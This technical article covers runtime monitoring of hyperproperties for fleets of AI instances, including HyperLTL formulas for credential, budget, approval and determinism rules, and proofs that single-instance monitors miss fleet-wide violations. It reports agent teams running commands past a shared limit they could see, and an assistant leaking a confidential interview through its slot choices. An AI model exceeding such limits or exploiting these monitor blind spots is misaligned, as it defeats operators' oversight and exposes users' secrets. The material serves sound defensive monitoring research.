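# Runtime monitoring of hyperproperties across deployed fleets of AI instances

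## Traces, hyperproperties and runtime monitors

Runtime monitoring checks a running computer system against a written requirement, using the events the system produces. Most monitors check one run of a program at a time. This is enough for a requirement such as "never write to the network after reading a private file", because each run satisfies or violates it independently of the others. Monitors of this kind can't check a requirement that relates several runs to each other. Computer scientists call a requirement on a set of runs a hyperproperty.

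Companies that operate AI models meet such requirements because they seldom run just one copy. An instance is one running copy of an AI model or agent, with its own inputs and actions. A fleet consists of all the instances to which a common rule applies, whether or not they communicate. Four rules for an imaginary fleet will serve as examples throughout:

- (a) At most two instances hold the deployment credential at once.
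- (b) The fleet spends at most 10 units a day.
- (c) Every deployment by one instance is approved by another.
- (d) Two instances given the same authorised input give the same output.

The deployment credential is a key that lets its holder put new software into service. A unit is whatever the operator measures spending in, perhaps dollars or hours of computing. A fleet that spends exactly 10 units in a day still complies with rule (b). An instance that approves its own deployment does not meet rule (c). Rule (c) leaves open whether the approval must come before the deployment, so whoever writes the rule as a formula will have to decide.

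"Authorised input" in rule (d) means the part of an instance's input that is allowed to influence its output. Two instances that receive the same authorised input and return different answers break the rule, even if one also had a confidential file open. Many language models generate text partly at random, so "output" should mean something coarser than the exact text, such as the decision to grant or refuse a request.

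### Events, traces and time

A monitor works from a record of events. To produce this record, the operator first picks a list of atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each step of a run, such as "this instance holds the credential". Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, treat an event as the set of atomic propositions that are true at one step. A trace is the recorded sequence of events from one run of one instance.

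Requirements on a trace usually involve time, and the standard language for them is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. LTL takes the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" and adds operators that refer to later steps. Suppose an instance waits for permission to release some software, gets it, and releases:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
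| True at that step | waiting | waiting | approved | deployed |

Standing at step 0, the operators work as follows.

- Next, written X, looks one step ahead. "X waiting" is true, because *waiting* is true at step 1.
- Eventually, written F, asks for at least one step from now on. "F deployed" is true, because of step 3.
- Always, written G, asks for every step from now on. "G waiting" is false, because step 2 breaks it. "G not (waiting and deployed)" is true, because no step has both.
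- Until, written U, asks that its second part come true at some step and that its first part hold at every step before that. "waiting U approved" is true. "waiting U deployed" is false, because the waiting stops at step 2 and the deployment comes only at step 3.

Whether a formula is true depends on the step at which it is evaluated. "F waiting" is true at step 0 and false at step 2. Operators can also be nested, as in "G (approved → F deployed)", which requires that a deployment eventually follow every approval. The trace above satisfies this formula. LTL needs only two temporal operators, next and until, because "eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not (eventually not φ)".

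The formula "waiting U cancelled" is false whatever follows the four recorded steps, because the waiting stopped before any cancellation, and a cancellation at step 4 would be too late. The truth of "F cancelled", however, depends on what happens after the record ends. The usual definitions avoid this problem by making every trace infinite. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) extends a finished run by repeating its last state forever. Under that convention, the instance above stays deployed forever and "F cancelled" is false. The convention can't settle the formula for a run still in progress, because its later states are unknown, so monitors need more than two possible answers.

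### From one trace to many

Formally, a trace property $P$ is the set of acceptable traces. Clarkson and Schneider model a system as the set $T$ of all its traces, and the system satisfies $P$ when every trace in $T$ belongs to $P$, or $T \subseteq P$. A hyperproperty $H$ is a set of *sets* of traces, and the system satisfies it when $T \in H$. One can therefore establish $T \subseteq P$ by judging each trace separately, but establishing $T \in H$ requires judging the set of traces as a whole.

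Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the difference with response times. "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" is a trace property, while "the mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second" is a hyperproperty. Suppose ten runs handle equally many requests, nine averaging 0.5 seconds and one averaging 3. The slow run violates the trace property, but the set of runs satisfies the hyperproperty because the other nine bring the overall mean down to 0.75 seconds.

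Removing traces from a set also cannot make it violate a trace property, since every remaining trace is still acceptable, but it can make the set violate some hyperproperties. For example, if the only record of an approval is in the approver's trace, deleting that trace makes a fleet that followed rule (c) appear to break it.

Among trace properties, the ones that suit a monitor best are safety properties, which forbid some "bad thing". On Clarkson and Schneider's account, which follows earlier work by Bowen Alpern and Schneider, the bad thing must show itself in finite time, and nothing that happens later may repair it. A network write after a file read qualifies on both counts. Hypersafety carries the idea over to sets, and the bad thing becomes a finite set $M$ of finite traces. Write $M \le T$ when each trace in $M$ is the beginning of some trace in $T$. A hyperproperty $S$ is then hypersafety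 if, for every set of traces $T$,

$$T \notin S \;\Rightarrow\; \exists M \,\big( M \le T \;\wedge\; \forall T' \,( M \le T' \Rightarrow T' \notin S )\big).$$

In words, whenever a system breaks the requirement, finitely many partial runs are enough to prove it, and extending those runs or adding others cannot undo the proof.

A hyperproperty is $k$-safety if $k$ traces are always enough to prove a violation (the definition just adds $|M| \le k$). Ordinary safety is the case $k = 1$. The security policy observational determinism is 2-safety. It requires that runs which look alike at the start to a user without access to secrets continue to look alike to that user, so two runs that start alike and then diverge are enough to prove a violation. Rule (d) is modelled on this policy.

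For larger $k$, Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into $k$ shares and must never output all of them, even across different executions. They also show that some hypersafety requirements are not k-safety for any $k$. One is the same requirement with no limit on the number of shares. Each violation has finite evidence, but no fixed number of traces is enough to show every violation.

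The bound is useful because it lets us apply methods for single traces to k-safety requirements. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety requirement on $k$ copies of the system placed side by side, where each step of the combined trace is a $k$-tuple of states.

Clarkson and Schneider class a limit on mean response time as hyperliveness, meaning that any finite set of partial runs can be extended to a system that satisfies it. However high the mean has been so far, enough quick responses in a new run can bring it back under the limit. No finite set of partial runs can therefore prove a breach, so the limit is not a hypersafety property.

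### HyperLTL

LTL formulas describe one trace at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended the language so that a formula can mention several traces at once, and called the result HyperLTL. Its grammar has two layers:

$$\psi ::= \exists \pi.\,\psi \mid \forall \pi.\,\psi \mid \varphi \qquad\quad \varphi ::= a_\pi \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \vee \varphi \mid \mathsf{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$$

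The variable $\pi$ stands for a trace. The first layer puts quantifiers at the front of the formula, where $\forall\pi$ means "for all traces $\pi$" and $\exists\pi$ means "there exists a trace $\pi$". The second layer is LTL, except that every atomic proposition is labeled with the trace it refers to, so $a_\pi$ means that $a$ is true on trace $\pi$ at the current step. Plain LTL is the special case with a single quantifier, usually an implicit "for all" (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2018, *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*).

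To evaluate a formula on a set of traces, one assigns an actual trace to each variable, as the quantifiers direct, and then checks the LTL part on the assigned traces. Stucki and colleagues work through a small case with the formula

$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\;\mathsf{G}\,(a_\pi \leftrightarrow a_{\pi'}),$$

which requires that any two traces agree about $a$ at every step. Take three traces. On $t_1$ and $t_2$, $a$ is true at steps 0 and 1, and the two agree from then on. On $t_3$, $a$ is false at step 0 and true at step 1. The two quantifiers range over nine ordered pairs, including each trace paired with itself. Five of the pairs pass: the three self-pairs, and $t_1$ with $t_2$ in either order. The pair $(t_1, t_3)$ fails at step 0, and since "for all" tolerates no exception, the set of three does not satisfy the formula.

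If the second quantifier is $\exists\pi'$ instead, any set of traces passes, because the formula then requires only that each trace agree with *some* trace, and every trace agrees with itself. This is easy to miss because "there is another one" in English excludes the thing itself, but "there exists" in HyperLTL does not. Unless the formula for rule (c) excludes matching a trace with itself, it would let an instance approve its own deployment.

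HyperLTL also assumes that traces advance in lockstep. X moves one step forward on all the assigned traces together, and the other temporal operators likewise compare step 5 of one trace with step 5 of another. Instances that start at different hours and work at different speeds may reach step 5 at different times, so "at once" in rule (a) has its intended meaning only if the fleet's operator first aligns the traces to a common clock.

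Traces of unequal length cause a related problem. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) presents a version of the finite-trace semantics in which evaluation stops at the end of the shortest trace being compared. If one instance ran for three steps and another for three hundred, a formula that compares them covers only the first three steps and misses a disagreement at step 40. Repeating the last state of the shorter run would let the formula cover the later steps, but it assumes that nothing changed after the run ended. That assumption may be right for a lasting condition such as "holds the credential", but it is wrong for an event such as "spends a unit".

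HyperLTL cannot express every hyperproperty either. Finkbeiner gives the example of a common deadline, a single point in time by which some proposition has come true on all traces.

### What a runtime monitor does

A monitor is a program that reads events while a system runs and returns a verdict on a requirement. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) describes an approach in which engineers write the requirement as a formula and a tool translates it into a monitor automatically. The paper contrasts this with model checking, which examines every run a system could produce and therefore needs an exact description of the system beforehand. A monitor needs no such description, but it examines only the runs that happen and gives no assurance about the rest. Monitoring in this sense only detects violations, so blocking a purchase or revoking a credential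 requires a separate mechanism that acts on the verdict.

A monitor can read events online, as they occur, or offline, from a recording. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019) note that an offline monitor for sets of traces may visit the steps in any order, and that working backwards from the end is more efficient. An online monitor has to take each step as it comes, but its verdict may arrive while an operator can still act on it. Either way, a monitor for hyperproperties generally has to store more than a monitor for LTL, because a new trace may conflict with one that finished long ago.

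A black-box monitor uses only the formula and the observed events, so it must allow for every conceivable continuation, including ones the system could never produce. Stucki and colleagues call a monitor gray-box if it also uses an approximate model of what the system can do, and white-box if that model is exact. Nobody has an exact model of everything a large language model might do with tools and a task, so black-box monitoring is the natural starting point for a fleet of AI instances.

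### Three verdicts

Consider the requirement "no deployment until the tests have passed". If a deployment comes first, the run has broken the requirement and nothing can mend it. If the tests pass first, the run has met the requirement for good, whatever it deploys afterwards. But if neither has happened yet, both "true" and "false" would be wrong answers. Bauer and colleagues use an example of the same form (nothing bad before initialisation) to argue that a monitor with two truth values misleads its users, and they add a third, "inconclusive". The three verdicts are:

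- violation, if every possible continuation breaks the requirement
- satisfaction, if every possible continuation meets it
- unknown, in all other cases.

A bad prefix is a finite record that forces a violation, and a good prefix is one that forces satisfaction. Bauer and colleagues' monitors return the verdict at the first event that determines it.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) treats "unknown" as the absence of a truth value, a placeholder for a verdict that does not exist yet, rather than as "probably fine" or "half true". Before any event has arrived, "eventually $a$" and "eventually not $a$" are both unknown. Yet "eventually $a$ or eventually not $a$" is already satisfied, since $a$ must be either true or false at the first step. If $b$ is unrelated to $a$, "eventually $a$ or eventually $b$" is still unknown, although its parts have the same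 verdicts as before. An operator who runs a separate monitor for each part of a rule therefore cannot always work out the verdict on the whole rule from the verdicts on the parts.

When a monitor checks a hyperproperty, its observations can grow in two ways, since recorded traces can get longer and new traces can be added. The requirement "some instance eventually completes a backup" is permanently satisfied once one trace contains a completed backup. If the requirement is instead that all traces agree about $a$, two traces that disagree are enough for a violation, but, as Stucki and colleagues observe, a monitor can never confirm that the requirement holds. It cannot determine whether it has seen every trace, so the verdict is still "unknown" even after a million instances agree.

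## Writing a fleet-wide limit as a formal property

A monitor can't check "at most two instances hold the deployment credential at once" until someone writes the rule as a formula, and the most obvious formula is wrong. The other three rules are easy to formalize incorrectly in other ways. Uncited formulas and short proofs below are original applications of published definitions to the example fleet.

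### Rule (a): three different instances

Let $c$ be the proposition "this instance holds the credential", and suppose the operator has aligned all traces to a common clock. A breach takes three holders, so the natural attempt quantifies over three traces:

$$\forall\pi_1.\,\forall\pi_2.\,\forall\pi_3.\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg(c_{\pi_1}\wedge c_{\pi_2}\wedge c_{\pi_3})$$

HyperLTL, however, lets several variables stand for the same trace. Even if only instance 7 holds the credential at step 4, assigning its trace to all three variables makes the formula false. The formula is therefore equivalent to $\forall\pi.\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg c_\pi$, an ordinary trace property that bans the credential altogether.

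The three variables must stand for three different instances. Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah face the same problem in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2019) when they translate counting into HyperLTL. They require any two of the traces to differ, at some step, on at least one proposition in a chosen set $A$. This suits their main example, a bound on the number of distinguishable outputs a program can produce, because two runs with the same output should count once.

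The condition is not enough for a fleet, because a *set* of traces contains each trace only once. Suppose an operator gives three instances the same task, and all three take the credential at step 2, return it at step 5 and otherwise act identically. Three instances held the credential at once, but the set contains only one trace and so satisfies the formula.

A multiset is a collection that may contain the same trace several times. Kontinen, Sandström and Virtema (2023), in *Set Semantics for Asynchronous TeamLTL*, write a multiset as a set of pairs $(i,t)$, each with a different index $i$. They then study using plain sets instead, since computations on sets are often easier. For one related logic, checking a formula is P-complete on sets and NP-complete on multisets, so a polynomial-time method exists for sets but none is known for multisets. A fleet operator can't replace multisets with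 sets, because the rule limits the number of copies and a set doesn't record it.

Writing the index into the trace itself solves the problem within ordinary HyperLTL. Each trace gets some extra propositions that encode the instance's identifier and keep their values throughout the run. With $b$ such propositions an operator can tell $2^b$ instances apart, so 20 are enough for about a million. Let $\pi \neq_{id} \pi'$ mean that the identifiers differ. Rule (a) becomes

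$$\forall\pi_1.\,\forall\pi_2.\,\forall\pi_3.\;\Big(\bigwedge_{i<j}\pi_i\neq_{id}\pi_j\Big)\rightarrow\mathsf{G}\,\neg(c_{\pi_1}\wedge c_{\pi_2}\wedge c_{\pi_3}).$$

The corrected formula is 3-safety. If a set of traces breaks it, three traces with different identifiers all have $c$ at some step $j$. Their finite prefixes through step $j$ prove the breach, since later events and additional instances can't change the fact that three instances held the credential at that step. Two traces can't prove a breach, because a fleet of just those two instances would comply.

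For the same reason, no HyperLTL formula with only two universal quantifiers can express rule (a). Such a formula holds for a set of traces exactly when it holds for every subset of one or two traces. A fleet with three simultaneous holders violates rule (a) even though every subset of one or two of its traces satisfies it.

### Rules (d) and (c): comparing and approving

Rule (d) needs no identifiers. A trace always agrees with itself, and two identical traces agree with each other, so merging them does no harm. Write $I$ for the propositions that describe the authorised input and $O$ for those that describe the output. Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah give observational determinism, the policy on which rule (d) is modelled, as

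$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\;\mathsf{G}(\pi=_I\pi')\rightarrow\mathsf{G}(\pi=_O\pi').$$

This version is awkward for a monitor, because it compares outputs only when the inputs agree forever. If two instances answer the same request differently, a difference between their inputs an hour later excuses them, so no finite record proves a violation. The variant that Finkbeiner and colleagues use in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* avoids this:

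$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\;(\pi=_O\pi')\;\mathsf{W}\;(\pi\neq_I\pi')$$

Here W is "weak until", which works like U except that its second part doesn't have to come true. The outputs must agree until the inputs first differ, so this version is a 2-safety property.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) states a requirement of the same shape for an AI agent that uses tools. The example is a scheduling assistant that is authorised to share when its user is free or busy. The slots it offers may depend on whether an hour is taken but not on the reason, such as a confidential interview. The formula has two adjustable functions. $D$ extracts the authorised part of the sensitive context (here, free or busy), and $\alpha$ extracts the part of the output that matters (the slots offered, any reason attached, the level of detail, the recipient). If two runs have the same ordinary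 inputs and the same value of $D$, they must have the same value of $\alpha$. Pandey and colleagues prove that this is a 2-safety property for every choice of $D$ and $\alpha$, but they concede that choosing them for a realistic workflow can take a lot of human judgement.

Strict equality is a stronger condition than secrecy requires. An assistant that picks at random among the free slots leaks nothing, but two of its runs may well offer different slots and so violate the formula. To allow this randomness, an operator has to choose a coarser $\alpha$ or replace equality with a statistical requirement.

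Rule (c) brings in an existential quantifier. Let $d$ mean "this instance deploys", and let $app(\pi',\pi)$ mean that the instance on trace $\pi'$ is at this step approving a deployment by the instance on trace $\pi$. If each run contains at most one deployment, and approval has to come first, the rule is

$$\forall\pi.\,\exists\pi'.\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg d_\pi\;\vee\;\big(\pi\neq_{id}\pi'\,\wedge\,(\neg d_\pi\;\mathsf{U}\;(app(\pi',\pi)\wedge\neg d_\pi))\big).$$

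The condition on identifiers stops an instance from approving itself. Each run is restricted to one deployment because the formula checks only the first. Repeating the condition for later deployments would not work, since $\exists\pi'$ requires a single approver for the entire run. If instance 5 approves the first deployment and instance 8 approves the second, the fleet has followed the rule, but no single $\pi'$ contains both approvals. The operator can avoid this problem by starting a new trace after every deployment.

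Rule (c) is not a hypersafety requirement, so it is not k-safety for any $k$. Clarkson and Schneider prove that removing traces from a set can never break a hypersafety requirement, but removing an approver's trace can break rule (c).

### Rule (b): how many traces prove an overspend?

If instances spend whole units, one per step, with no refunds, then an overspend in one day's traces contains at least eleven charges. Any eleven of them lie on at most eleven traces, so eleven finite traces are always enough to prove the overspend. Ten are not always enough, because if eleven instances spend one unit each, any ten of them have spent exactly 10 units in total and comply. Rule (b) is therefore 11-safety.

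The limit can be written as a HyperLTL formula, but doing so would be tedious. HyperLTL has no addition, so the formula has to list every way instances might split eleven charges, such as eleven instances with one each, one instance with all eleven, or two instances with six and five. There are 56 such patterns, and for a cap of 99 units there would be about 190 million.

The number of traces also depends on the smallest possible charge. If instances can spend hundredths of a unit, a breach may be spread over 1,001 traces with 0.01 units on each. If charges can be arbitrarily small, no fixed $k$ works. For any $k$, suppose $k+1$ instances spend $10/k$ units each. Any $k$ of them spend exactly 10 units in total, which is within the limit, but all $k+1$ together spend $10 + 10/k$. The rule is still hypersafety, since every overspend shows up in finitely many finite traces. It has the same structure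 as Clarkson and Schneider's secret-sharing requirement with no limit on the number of shares.

*Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, contains a similar result about constraints. For every fixed $k$, there is a finite collection of constraints such that any $k$ of them are jointly satisfiable but the whole collection is not. The paper also cautions that a problem that only shows up globally need not be hard to compute. The same is true of budgets, since adding up a thousand small charges is easy even though HyperLTL can't express it.

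### Languages that can count and add

Several formal languages go beyond HyperLTL by including numbers, and they count different things.

The counting quantifier of Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah is the smallest change to HyperLTL. An expression such as $\#\sigma{:}A.\,\psi\leq n$ means that at most $n$ traces $\sigma$ satisfy $\psi$, where traces that agree on the propositions in $A$ count once. Every such expression provably has a HyperLTL equivalent, but for an upper bound of $n$ the equivalent needs $n+1$ universal quantifiers. The counting expression is shorter, and it is faster to check against a model of a system before the system runs. For an upper bound of $n$, the standard HyperLTL algorithm takes time exponential in $n$, while Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah's counting algorithm needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using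 Trace Enumeration Relations* (2020) lets the user write an explicit formula for when two traces count as different, and a fleet operator could put the identifier in that formula.

Both versions count traces, but rule (b) is about units. With identifiers in $A$, the expression $\#\sigma{:}A.\,\mathsf{F}\,spend_\sigma\leq 10$ allows ten instances to spend any amount, so ten instances that spend 50 units each satisfy it. The quantifier also doesn't directly capture "at once" in rule (a), because it evaluates $\psi$ over the whole length of each trace and then counts the traces that satisfy it.

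First-order temporal logic with aggregation works on the charges themselves. Each event carries data, such as $spend(i,e,u)$ for "instance $i$ makes charge number $e$ of $u$ units", and the language can count and sum these data. Rule (b) then becomes "always, the sum of $u$ over all charges in the past 24 hours is at most 10". The duplicate problem would return without the charge number $e$, because two one-unit charges by the same instance would be the same fact, and a language that collects facts in sets would count them only once. To write the formula, the operator must also decide what "a day" means. A fleet that spends 10 units at 11 p.m. and 10 more at 1 a.m. complies with a limit of 10 per calendar day but breaks a limit of 10 per 24 hours.

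Stream languages look more like programs. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called RTLola with an example about payments. The inputs are user numbers and amounts. The specification starts a running sum for each new user and raises an alarm if the largest sum exceeds 500. A second alarm signals too many transactions within a sliding time window. If instances replaced users and a sum replaced the maximum, the first alarm would monitor a fleet budget. *FairMon* (2026), a tool built on RTLola, can also compute probabilities over sliding windows, over the full history or across all the separate streams.

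Quantitative language automata don't fit rule (b) because their operations for combining traces don't include a sum. As defined in *Quantitative Language Automata* (Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues, 2025), these automata assign a number to each trace, such as its long-run average cost, and then combine the numbers of all traces into one, for example by taking the smallest, largest or expected value. An operator could use them to ask about the most expensive run a model can produce. Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues state that automata with these operations can't express the counting properties of Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah.

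### The joint log argument

The payment example in RTLola needs no trace quantifiers because it reads one stream that contains everyone's transactions. This suggests that a fleet-wide limit may not need a hyperproperty. The argument for this is a synthesis, not a published theorem, and has five premises.

1. Whether the fleet kept to its limit on Tuesday depends only on events that happened on Tuesday.
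2. The operator can merge those events into one ordered record, the joint log, and tag each event with its instance.
3. The joint log is itself a trace. Clarkson and Schneider leave open what a state of a trace contains, so "instance 7 spends 2 units at 14:05" is a perfectly good one.
4. Tuesday's log keeps or breaks the limit on its own, whatever Wednesday's log contains.
5. A requirement that each trace meets or breaks on its own is a trace property.

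So rule (b) is a trace property of the joint log, and specifically a safety property, because the log up to the first charge that takes the total above 10 is a bad prefix. A monitor needs one counter, which it sets to zero at midnight and increases with every charge. After charges of 4, 3, 2.5 and 0.6 units, the counter is at 10.1 and the monitor returns "violation". Only the total matters, not how many instances made the charges or how small each charge was, so the number $k$ is no longer needed.

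Others have taken similar approaches. Clarkson and Schneider's reduction of k-safety to ordinary safety also places several traces side by side in a single trace, but it does this for every possible choice of $k$ runs, whereas a joint log records the one combination that the whole fleet actually produced. The slides *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA* combine several executions into one for some hyperproperties and use a linear-time logic to analyze the result. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes that operating systems running AI agents use a trusted program to add the expected lasting loss from each action to one running balance, which can cover many agents.

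The step most likely to fail in practice is premise 2, since somebody has to collect the log, completely and in the right order. If the operator manages it, the argument reaches beyond sums. A complete log with identifiers determines the set of traces, so *any* requirement on the runs that took place becomes a trace property of the log. What changes from rule to rule is how much the monitor has to remember:

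| Rule | On separate traces | What a monitor of the joint log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| (a) credential | 3-safety | the number of current holders |
| (b) spending | 11-safety for whole units, no fixed k for arbitrarily small charges | the total so far |
| (c) approval | not hypersafety | approvals that no deployment has used yet |
| (d) same output | 2-safety | the output given for each authorised input |

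Rule (c) changes most. If the log is complete and in order, a deployment with no earlier approval by another instance is a violation as soon as it occurs, because no approval with an earlier date can be added later. With separate traces, it is always possible that another trace containing the approval will appear.

How one formalizes a fleet-wide limit also depends on what one calls a run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property as a temporal formula about the finite trace of one agent's plan. A fleet-wide limit fits this definition only if one treats the fleet as the agent and the joint log as its trace. Baumeister and colleagues do the reverse, dividing a single execution of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, into independent trials to estimate how often it rates members of different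 groups as high-risk.

### Runs that happened and runs that could happen

The philosophical argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which isn't true of every rule. Clarkson and Schneider's set of traces contains every *possible* execution of a system, whereas a monitor has only the runs that took place.

A budget should not be defined as a total over the set of possible runs, because that set includes runs that may never happen. A model that could take on any of a million one-unit tasks has a million such runs available before anybody starts it, and their total of a million units doesn't show how much the fleet will use on a given day. Averages over possible runs are also a problem. Clarkson and Schneider note that their limit on mean response time needs a definition of the mean of an infinite set, and that for some sets no such mean exists. An operator can sensibly require every possible day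 to stay within 10 units, but that is again a trace property, applied to each possible joint log.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) sets a fleet-level budget $B$ and requires that the expected number of violations not exceed it. This budget limits what could happen, weighted by probability. A fleet can satisfy it and still have many more violations than expected on a given day, so it can't replace a cap on the actual total.

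Secrecy is the reverse case. Suppose an instance has read a confidential file and refuses a request. Whether the file influenced the refusal depends on what the instance would have done with a different file, and that run may never take place. Pandey and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that behave partly at random. For any single observed run, one can construct an agent that ignores the secret and another that leaks it, both of which could have produced exactly that run. A monitor that sees only that run can't tell which agent produced it, so it could be wrong whether or not it raises an alarm. Comparing runs with different secrets helps, but for such agents it gives only statistical evidence.

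Rule (d) therefore contains two requirements that are easy to confuse. The first is that no two instances in today's log gave different outputs for the same authorised input. This is a trace property of the joint log, and a lookup table is enough to check it. The second is that the output does not depend on anything unauthorised. This requirement concerns possible runs, so merging the actual runs into one log doesn't make it a trace property of that log. If every instance that received a certain request had the same confidential file open, the log contains no comparison that could reveal a leak from that file.

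### Does flattening lose information?

Instances run at the same time on different machines, so recording their events in a single sequence can impose an order that the events didn't have. Suppose instances 1 and 4 hold the credential. Instance 4 returns it and instance 9 takes it at nearly the same moment, and the clocks are too coarse to tell which came first. The verdict then depends on which event the log happens to list first. If that is the return, the log never shows more than two holders. Otherwise it briefly shows three, which breaks rule (a).

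The choice of time model can change what a formula means. Kontinen and colleagues illustrate this with the formula "eventually terminated", evaluated on a whole collection of traces. If all traces advance in lockstep, the formula requires a common time by which every trace has terminated, whereas if each advances at its own pace, it requires only that every trace terminate at some time.

The usual reply is to put more information into the states. Clarkson and Schneider show how to encode state machines, labelled transition systems and probabilistic systems as sets of traces in this way, though they have not examined models of execution that resist such an encoding. A joint log can likewise record the earliest and latest time each event may have occurred and which message it followed. A monitor for rule (a) could then return "violation" only if every order consistent with those records has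 three simultaneous holders. In the example, it would correctly return "unknown".

For rule (b) the objection matters much less, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. As long as each charge falls on a definite day and there are no refunds, every ordering of the log gives the same total and the same verdict at midnight. The order does determine which charge takes the fleet over its limit. If two instances each try to spend the last remaining unit at the same moment, a mechanism that blocks overspending has to refuse the one that comes second in the log.

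## Why checks on single instances miss fleet-wide violations

The usual safeguard for an AI agent inspects one action or one run at a time. It can miss a fleet-wide violation when the rule limits a total across runs, because no single run contains that total. It can also miss one when the rule compares runs, because each run looks acceptable on its own. The two problems have different proofs and remedies.

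### A total that no instance sees

Suppose the example fleet has spent nothing today and its limit is 10 units. Two instances each check that 6 units is within the limit, and each spends 6. The fleet has now spent 12, although neither check contained an error. *Global Coherence* states in Proposition 3.3 that for any budget $B \geq 1$ shared by two or more agents, two spends can each pass their own check against the same earlier total and still add up to more than $B$. This is proved by the case where two agents each spend the whole budget from a starting total of zero, which makes the combined total $2B$. In database terms, independent spending is not invariant-confluent, meaning that two states that each respect the limit can merge into one that breaks it.

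Stricter checks on each instance can still keep the fleet's total spending within its limit. If ten instances may each spend at most 1 unit, the fleet can't exceed 10. But an instance that needs 6 units has to stop at 1, even if the others spend nothing.

*Global Coherence* also reports an experiment on TeamBench, a benchmark in which a Planner writes the plan, an Executor runs commands and a Verifier checks the result. One model, gpt-6-sol, filled all three roles. On one task, the whole team had a limit of 20 commands. Five teams worked as usual, five saw a live count of their commands, and five worked behind a guard that blocked every command after the twentieth.

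| Condition | Teams over the limit | Commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team with a live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
| Team behind a guard | 0 of 5 | exactly 20 |

The guard's result is zero by design, because a team can't run a command that the guard refuses. The live-count result is more informative, because one might expect agents that can see the total to stop in time. Proposition 3.3 doesn't explain why they didn't, since it concerns agents that can't see the total. If three agents each check a current count before issuing one command, the total can reach 22 at most, when all three read 19 and go ahead simultaneously. A median of 29 suggests that agents kept issuing commands when the count was already above the limit, so this condition mostly measured whether agents respect the limit when they can see the total.

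Average partial progress on the task was 0.874 with the guard and 0.860 without it, so the guard did no visible harm, though five runs per condition are too few to reveal a small loss. An earlier version of the guard failed completely because it counted entries in the task's internal ledger, which the task already limited, while the teams ran between 22 and 67 shell commands. To limit usage, an operator has to count the same unit that the rule limits.

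### Runs that look acceptable until compared

Pandey and colleagues prove a stronger result about rules that compare runs. Their scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free or busy, but not why. In two runs, the assistant reads the calendar, works out which slots are free and proposes one. The same slots are free in both. In run A, one of the busy hours is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In run B, the same hour is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11.

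Both offers are for free slots, and neither message mentions the interview. A guard that checks each action therefore finds no violation in either run. But the authorised information was identical in both runs and only the interview differed, so the interview must have caused the difference in the offers. If the assistant always behaves this way, anyone who knows that can infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

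The rule requires two such runs to disclose the same thing. A set that contains only run B satisfies the rule because run B can only be compared with itself, and it always matches. The same is true for every possible run. Pandey and colleagues call this the singleton fact.

Their Theorem 3 follows almost immediately. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag a run that complies on its own. Every run does comply on its own, so the monitor flags nothing and detects no violation of the rule. The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor reaches its decisions, so replacing a weak model with a strong one doesn't help.

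The theorem matters only if the authorised information does not fully determine the output, as is the case for most useful assistants. If the software forced the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, the two runs above could not both occur and there would be nothing to detect.

The same argument applies to rule (a) in the example fleet. One instance can't be three simultaneous holders of the credential, so every single trace complies with the rule, and a single-trace monitor without false alarms detects no breach of it. However, one instance can break the limit in rule (b) alone by spending 11 units, and a monitor on that instance can catch it. The monitor misses only the overspends that several instances build up together.

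Theorem 3 could be read as doing little more than unpacking a definition, and Pandey and colleagues describe its ingredients as classical. The result depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. If the log of run B contained the sentence "offer 11, to leave a gap after the interview", a human reviewer would reasonably report a leak. Run B would still comply on its own, however, so the report would be a false alarm by the theorem's definition. An operator could add a separate rule against citing unauthorised reasons in the log, and a single-run monitor could enforce it, but the monitor would miss an agent that left those reasons out.

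### Why random behaviour makes detection statistical

For agents that choose partly at random, Pandey and colleagues replace the requirement of equal outputs with a requirement that the disclosure be statistically independent of the hidden context, given the authorised information. They prove in Theorem 4 that a single run can't establish whether an agent meets this requirement.

Comparing two runs isn't enough to identify a leak either, because a harmless assistant that picks between slots 10 and 11 with equal probability gives different answers in half of all pairs. A monitor therefore has to compare frequencies, and the number of runs it needs depends on the size of the leak. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 half of the time when the calendar contains no interview, and 90 percent of the time when it contains one. A standard test at the 5 percent level needs roughly 20 runs of each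 kind to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the second figure is 51 percent instead, the same test needs about 39,000 runs of each kind.

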